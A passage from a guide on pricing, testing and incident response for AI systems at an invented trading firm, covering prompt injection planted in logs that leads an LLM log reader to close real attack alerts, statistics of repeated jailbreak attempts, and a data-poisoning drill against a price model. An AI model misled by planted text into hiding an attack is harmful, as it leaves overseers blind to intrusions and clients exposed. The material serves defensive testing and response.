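The second data feed costs $200,000, so to break even it must reduce the risk of a $10 million loss by 2 percentage points. If the baseline risk is 2 per cent, the feed would have to catch every case of tampering to break even. If the baseline is 4 per cent, it would have to catch half. The decision therefore depends on whether the risk of tampering is above 2 per cent, and news of an attack on a data supplier could raise the estimate enough to justify the purchase.

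Adversarial training would need to reduce the risk by 3 points to justify its cost, but the total risk is only half a point. Even an improved version that removed all of the risk would not be worthwhile at the same cost unless the risk were at least six times as high.

If every probability in the table were wrong by the same factor, the order would stay the same. If they were all five times too high, the ratios would fall to 1.8 for command rights, 1.1 for the second approver and 0.5 for masking, so only the first two would still be worth buying. Errors that differ between protections are more serious because they can change the order. For example, if the team had overestimated only the benefit of removing command rights, by a factor of two, the second approver would move ahead.

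People should not estimate probabilities that their own projects depend on. The news may also influence whoever makes the estimates. In a follow-up survey in May 2026, 85 per cent of IBM's respondents planned to increase security spending after learning what frontier AI could do to attack them. In the original survey, 64 per cent had planned to do so because of their own breach.

### Losses the firm could not survive

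The expected-loss formula gives the same annual figure, $200,000, for a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million. But if Larkfield has $15 million of capital, it could survive the first loss several times, while the second would bankrupt it.

Yearly probabilities also make such losses seem remote. A 5 per cent chance each year amounts to a 40 per cent chance of at least one loss in ten years, if the years are independent. The second approver lowers the yearly chance to 1 per cent and the ten-year chance to about 10 per cent.

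The average cost of a breach, about $5 million, is a poor guide to the largest losses. Verizon's review of the year describes a ransomware attack in September 2025 that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and caused £1.9 billion of damage. Trading has also produced very large losses, such as Knight Capital's.

Larkfield's directors should therefore decide separately how much risk of bankruptcy they will accept. If they set the maximum at 1 per cent a year for any one cause, they have to fund the second approver before the removal of command rights, even though the second approver has the lower ratio. They could also reduce the size of the loss by tightening the limits on position size. This may be more reliable than reducing the probability of the loss, because the directors can check a limit but can only estimate a probability.

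### Duties that come before the ranking

The law requires some protections even if their ratio is low. If Larkfield trades in the European Union, for example, the rules on reviewing changes to algorithms may make the second approver compulsory. The formula can still help the firm choose between two lawful ways of meeting a requirement.

Treating the fine as another loss in the table would be a mistake. A firm that compared the fine with the cost of complying might decide to break the law, and its written calculation would be evidence that it did so deliberately. Delay in fixing a documented weakness can also be expensive, as Two Sigma found when it failed to act promptly on its employees' warnings.

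The formula also counts only Larkfield's own losses, but a stolen log that exposes clients' passwords would harm the clients too. A contract or data protection law may require the firm to protect them, even if masking the logs costs more than it saves the firm.

### What the Gordon-Loeb model and NIST's profile add

The ratio shows whether a protection is worth its price, but not how much of it to buy. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb addressed that question in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm spends an amount z on protecting something, and its yearly probability of a loss falls from v to S(z), with each extra dollar achieving less than the last. The firm chooses z to maximise

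net benefit = (v − S(z)) × loss − z

Larkfield should stop spending when another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Suppose the expected loss from harmful commands starts at $500,000 (10 per cent of $5 million), and each $50,000 the firm spends halves what remains. The first $50,000 saves $250,000, the second $125,000 and the third $62,500. A fourth would save only $31,250, less than it costs, so the firm should stop at $150,000.

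For the two families of curves they examined, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without protection. Larkfield's expected loss from harmful commands is $500,000 a year, so it should spend no more than about $184,000 on preventing them. For the data feed, the expected loss is $200,000 and the limit is about $74,000, well below the $200,000 price. Other researchers have since constructed curves for which the best amount is higher, so the 37 per cent limit is a useful check against overspending but does not always hold. The limit should not be treated as a target either, since the best amount may be much lower.

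Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable asset is not always the best one to spend on, because protecting it may cost too much. Larkfield's LLM is a plausible example, since making the model resist every false claim in a log might cost more than the firm could save, whereas limiting its commands is cheap.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile helps a team notice what the table has left out. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework groups desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The profile adds considerations for AI to these outcomes and suggests how urgent each outcome is. It contains no costs or probabilities, so it can't replace the ratios. The December 2025 version was a preliminary draft for public comment, so a team should check for a newer one before citing the profile in a budget request.

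Larkfield's five candidates mostly aim to prevent attacks. Only the second data feed would also help to detect one, and it is too expensive for the estimated risk. A firm that followed the ranking strictly would spend nothing on detecting that a model had been misled or on recovering afterwards. The team should add detection and recovery measures to the table, with estimates of how much each would reduce the size of a loss.

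## Testing the protections and responding when a model has been misled

Most of the probabilities in Larkfield's spending table are guesses. The team can replace some of these guesses with measurements by running controlled attacks on its own systems. Staff can also use these tests to practise noticing when a model has been misled and repairing the damage.

### Testing the log reader through the real pipeline

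Testers should send their requests to the portal from outside the firm, as an attacker would. If they paste text straight into the LLM, they skip the programs that shorten, decode or mask it, so the result may be too high or too low. Each request should carry a unique number so the testers can find it in the SIEM, the LLM's input and the answer.

The planted text should be harmless even if it works. It might blame an outage on a nonexistent program and recommend restarting that program. If the summary names the program as the cause, the text has misled the model. Software should intercept any command the agent issues during the test, as Shah's software did in LogJack. Somebody on duty also has to know which requests are tests, in case a real attack arrives at the same time.

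Larkfield needs four groups of records, including harmless controls:

| Activity | Without planted text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How often does the model raise a false alarm? | How often does it report an invented incident? |
| Attack | How often does the model miss it anyway? | How often does it miss it now? |

Suppose each group has 100 records, and the model misses 8 attacks in the group without planted text and 20 in the group with it. The planted text then accounts for about 12 of those 20 misses. If a new filter cuts the 20 misses to 5 but raises false alarms from 10 to 60, engineers will probably start ignoring the alerts.

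The team should also run the attacks with the protections switched off. *AutoDojo* found that its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a useless filter would have appeared to stop nearly every attack on that model.

The way a test defines success can affect the measured success rate more than the attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried to get harmful answers from three models by translating the requests into languages such as Zulu. When they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 96 per cent. When another LLM judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7 per cent. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed merely translated the request back into English.

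Larkfield can avoid some of this by scoring events, such as whether the alert stayed open and which command the agent issued. Summaries still need a judge, so a person should check a random sample of the judge's scores, including those for attacks it marked as failed.

The team should repeat the test after every change of model, instructions or log format, and record which model answered. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, a safety filter redirected 95 per cent of the answered requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also had to correct earlier results after a default setting changed and Gray Swan, which ran the tests, unknowingly tested models with extended reasoning switched on.

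### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command in 160 LogJack trials, but its true rate need not be zero. If each trial has the same probability p of success, the chance of 160 failures in a row is (1 − p)^160. A 95 per cent confidence interval conventionally leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so its upper limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^160 = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) = 0.023

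The true rate could therefore be as high as 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success within about 30 independent attempts. For other numbers of trials, dividing 3.7 by the number gives nearly the same answer as the full formula:

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on the true rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 32 | 10.9 |
| 160 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 6,000 | 0.06 |
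| 15,000 | 0.025 |

The first row matters because Shah used 32 attack records five times each. If a model always treats the same record the same way, the four repeats add no information, and the limit is 10.9 per cent. The correct limit probably lies between the two figures. Larkfield would learn more from 160 different records than from 32 repeated ones.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 2,000 people tried to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated one might succeed. The limits in the table apply only to further attempts of the same kind.

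Failed attacks are better evidence that a defence works when the attacker has been learning from them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary software filter that checked the model's answers before users received them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Larkfield could use such a filter to stop passwords leaking, but it would not detect a false diagnosis.

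### When the attacker can try again

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time sounds like a small risk. But an outsider can send Larkfield's portal 100 requests in a few minutes, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 0.63, or 63 per cent

Real attempts are seldom independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of five harmful tasks on a 2024 Claude model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports results for newer models. The table compares these results, and those from one of Anthropic's coding tests, with the results expected if attempts were independent. All figures are percentages.

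| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's five tasks | 57 | 80 within 25 | Almost 100 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 within 15 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 within 15 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.7 | 68 within 200 | 99.6 |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If repeated attacks always succeed eventually on four of five targets and never on the fifth, no number of attempts will raise the average success rate above 80 per cent.

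*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by letting the success rate vary from request to request. In a simple case of its model, where the average rate is 1 per cent, the share of requests that have never succeeded after n attempts is 99 / (99 + n). After 100 attempts, about half have succeeded, compared with 63 per cent under the independent formula. After 1,000, 9 per cent have still not succeeded, whereas the independent formula gives almost none.

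Earlier attempts can also change the odds of later ones. An attacker may learn from each failure and improve, or Larkfield may block the attacker's address after the tenth request, which prevents further attempts from that address.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts before the test, so that nobody can stop when the results look good, and reporting the success rate both per attempt and overall. Larkfield might make 20 attempts on each of 50 records and count the records on which the attacker succeeds at least once. If the attacker never succeeds, the cautious upper limit on the share of vulnerable records is about 7 per cent, calculated from the 50 records rather than the 1,000 attempts.

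### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

A fixed test measures resistance to attacks that already exist. In the coding test in the table, 2.7 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 91 per cent of its attempts on the same 40 scenarios succeeded. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker had been trained on those scenarios and made 200 attempts at each, which few real attackers could do.

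CAISI's testers avoided the first problem by developing their attacks on some tasks and measuring them on others. The success rate still rose from 11 per cent for the best existing attack to 81 per cent for the best new one, and the new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about Larkfield's set-up.

Larkfield can run a modest version of this test. A tester, perhaps with an LLM's help, gets a week to mislead the log reader and sees its verdict after each attempt. The team withholds half of the test records from whoever adjusts the protections and uses that half only for the final measurement.

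A test attack may fail because the tester is weak rather than because the protections work. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a method of training models to resist injection, tried an automated attacker that never received useful feedback on which attempts were better, and declined to count the failed attack as evidence of safety. Larkfield's tester should therefore first show a successful attack on the unprotected system.

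### Replaying a bad day to the price model

For the price model, the team can replay recorded market data to a copy of the trading system that sends its orders to a simulated exchange. The team then alters the recording. One version adds 1,000 shares to the selling side, another repeats an old price for a minute, and a third moves a decimal point. The team records the forecasts, the orders and the checks that flag a problem.

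The team should test the limits separately, replacing the price model with a small program that tries to buy as many shares as possible, at any price, as fast as it can. The limits alone should stop it. If the limit is 5,000 shares and the organisation holds 4,000, with buy orders open for another 800, an order for 200 more should pass and one for 201 should be blocked. The team should also test the stop switch while the order program is frozen.

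The replay should also include days without manipulation, both quiet ones and the most volatile on record, to show how often a limit would interrupt legitimate trading. A replay can't show how other traders would have reacted to the extra orders, so it tests Larkfield's controls better than it estimates an attacker's profit.

### The records an investigation needs

In their survey of LLM agents that trade, Ren and colleagues propose a simple test: can a reviewer reconstruct a single decision from the records alone? None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything this would require. Larkfield's two systems would need the following:

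| Record | Log-reading agent | Price model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The text the LLM received, with links to the original log records | The feature values and the order-book messages behind them |
| Version | The model that answered, its instructions and settings, the masking templates | The signed weights and the feature code |
| Output | The summary, the verdict and every proposed command | The forecast and the order |
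| Checks and people | The policy's result, who approved the command and what that person saw | The limits' results and any override |
| Outcome | What the command did and whether the alert stayed open | The exchange's confirmation |

Every entry needs a timestamp and an identifier that links it to the next, so that an investigator can follow one log record to every alert and command it influenced. Neither system's account should be able to edit the store. Ren and colleagues treat a record that an agent can rewrite as no more reliable than the agent's own report of what it did.

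Larkfield can't recreate a missing answer by asking the LLM again. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which leading models were between 50 and 96 per cent repeatable on identical inputs. Larkfield's linear model always returns the same forecast from the same numbers, so its feature values and weights are enough to recreate a missing forecast.

Full records are also worth stealing. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent's monitoring system that stores customers' card numbers in plain text. Investigators would like to keep everything, but European data protection law requires firms to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Ren and colleagues explain that US rules require brokers that keep electronic records either to use storage that nobody can overwrite or to keep a history from which they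 can restore altered records. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading.

Larkfield can avoid much of the conflict by sorting the records by content. Weights, forecasts and market data contain nothing about clients, so it can keep them for years. It might encrypt the text that the LLM read, limit access to two people and delete it after 90 days, while keeping the verdicts, versions and keyed fingerprints for longer. If somebody discovers an attack on day 120, Larkfield can use the fingerprints to check whether a suspected text was present, but it can't recover an unknown text from them. It has to accept that loss or keep the text longer.

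### What to do when a model has been misled

The engineer on call needs a short written procedure:

1. Suspend the component's permissions. For the agent, disable the account that runs its commands and its right to close alerts. For the price model, use the stop switch.
2. Fall back to something simpler. Alerts go straight to a person, and traders either work by hand or stay out of the market.
3. Save the exact inputs, the versions and the outputs, and suspend automatic deletion before it removes any of them.
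4. Trace the fault back to the first tainted input, then forward to every decision that used it.
5. Repair those decisions. Reopen the closed alerts, reverse the commands, and decide which trading positions to unwind.
6. Restore an approved version, repeat the tests with the text or data from the incident, and return the permissions one at a time.

The engineer should take the first step on suspicion alone. Larkfield's staff lost some sleep when they went a few hours without an agent, and the firm can measure such disruption in a drill.

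Once reviewers have found the cause, it is easy to neglect tracing forward to the decisions it affected. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a false headline leads an agent to store a favourable opinion of a company. The agent buys the company's shares two days later and again two days after that, and a loss on the ninth day prompts a review. The reviewer has to find both purchases but leave alone a bond trade that did not depend on the headline. A review that starts only after a loss will also miss some attacks. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, the median loss from a successful attack on a team of trading agents was zero.

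Zhang and colleagues include returning to an earlier model among the possible remedies. But if planted text misled the approved version, restoring that version also restores the weakness. Larkfield should first mask the field the text came through or remove the command it triggered. If an intruder changed the model's weights, restoring the approved ones solves the problem, provided the intruder no longer has access.

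### An exercise for the log reader

The team sets up a copy of the portal with a deliberate flaw and a table of invented clients, and connects it to the real SIEM and LLM. Over two weeks, a tester uses SQL injection to copy the table. The tester claims in the browser descriptions that the traffic is an approved security scan. The attacks raise 12 alerts, and the LLM closes four. The staff learn only of a client's complaint that a stranger knows his address.

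Several signs could reveal the fault. The calendar of planned tests contains no scan. The portal's replies to some requests were far larger than usual. All four summaries mention an approval that appears only in a field that an outsider wrote.

Many familiar signs of an attack would be absent. Nothing crashed, no malware ran and nobody altered a log. The SIEM's rules fired correctly, the LLM returned no error, and its summaries cited real records. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded against all 13 models. The weekly sample of closed alerts might not reveal the problem either. If staff review 5 per cent of closed alerts, they have about a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four.

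The correct response is to suspend the model's right to close alerts, save its inputs and look for other alerts affected by the same claim. The tester should vary the wording of the claim, so that a search for one phrase finds only some of these alerts. Staff will find more of them by listing every alert that the model closed because of an authorisation and checking each one against the calendar. The team scores the exercise by how long staff took to suspend that right, how many of the 12 affected alerts they found, and how many unrelated alerts they wrongly included.

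### An exercise for the price model

The tester plays a data supplier that an attacker has broken into. On three evenings, the tester adds false records to the price history on a copy of the trading system. The nightly refit lowers the imbalance weight from 2 to 1.82, then 1.66, then 1.5, the lowest value Larkfield permits. Each change is smaller than the 10 per cent allowed. With an imbalance of 0.2 and a price change of 0.4 cents, the forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.5 cents, which is no longer above the threshold for buying.

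The model triggers no limits because it is placing fewer orders, not larger ones. The signatures are valid because the refitting program did produce the weights. The live model matches the approved version. The accounts show no sudden loss because the harm is profit that Larkfield failed to make.

The clearest sign is three falls in a row that end at the edge of the permitted range. Somebody could also replay the day's market data with last week's weights and find that the old version would have traded more. The third sign is that some of the supplier's prices differ from the exchange's confirmations of Larkfield's own trades. A real change in the market could explain the first two signs but not the third.

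The staff should stop trading and the nightly refit, restore the weights from before the first false record, and rebuild the history from clean data. They should then replay all three days with the old weights and list the trades that would have been different. Only those positions need review, and the head of trading should decide on each one, with the usual limits still in force. If the staff restore the weights but forget to rebuild the history, the next refit will lower the weights again, so the tester should let the exercise run another night to check whether this happens.
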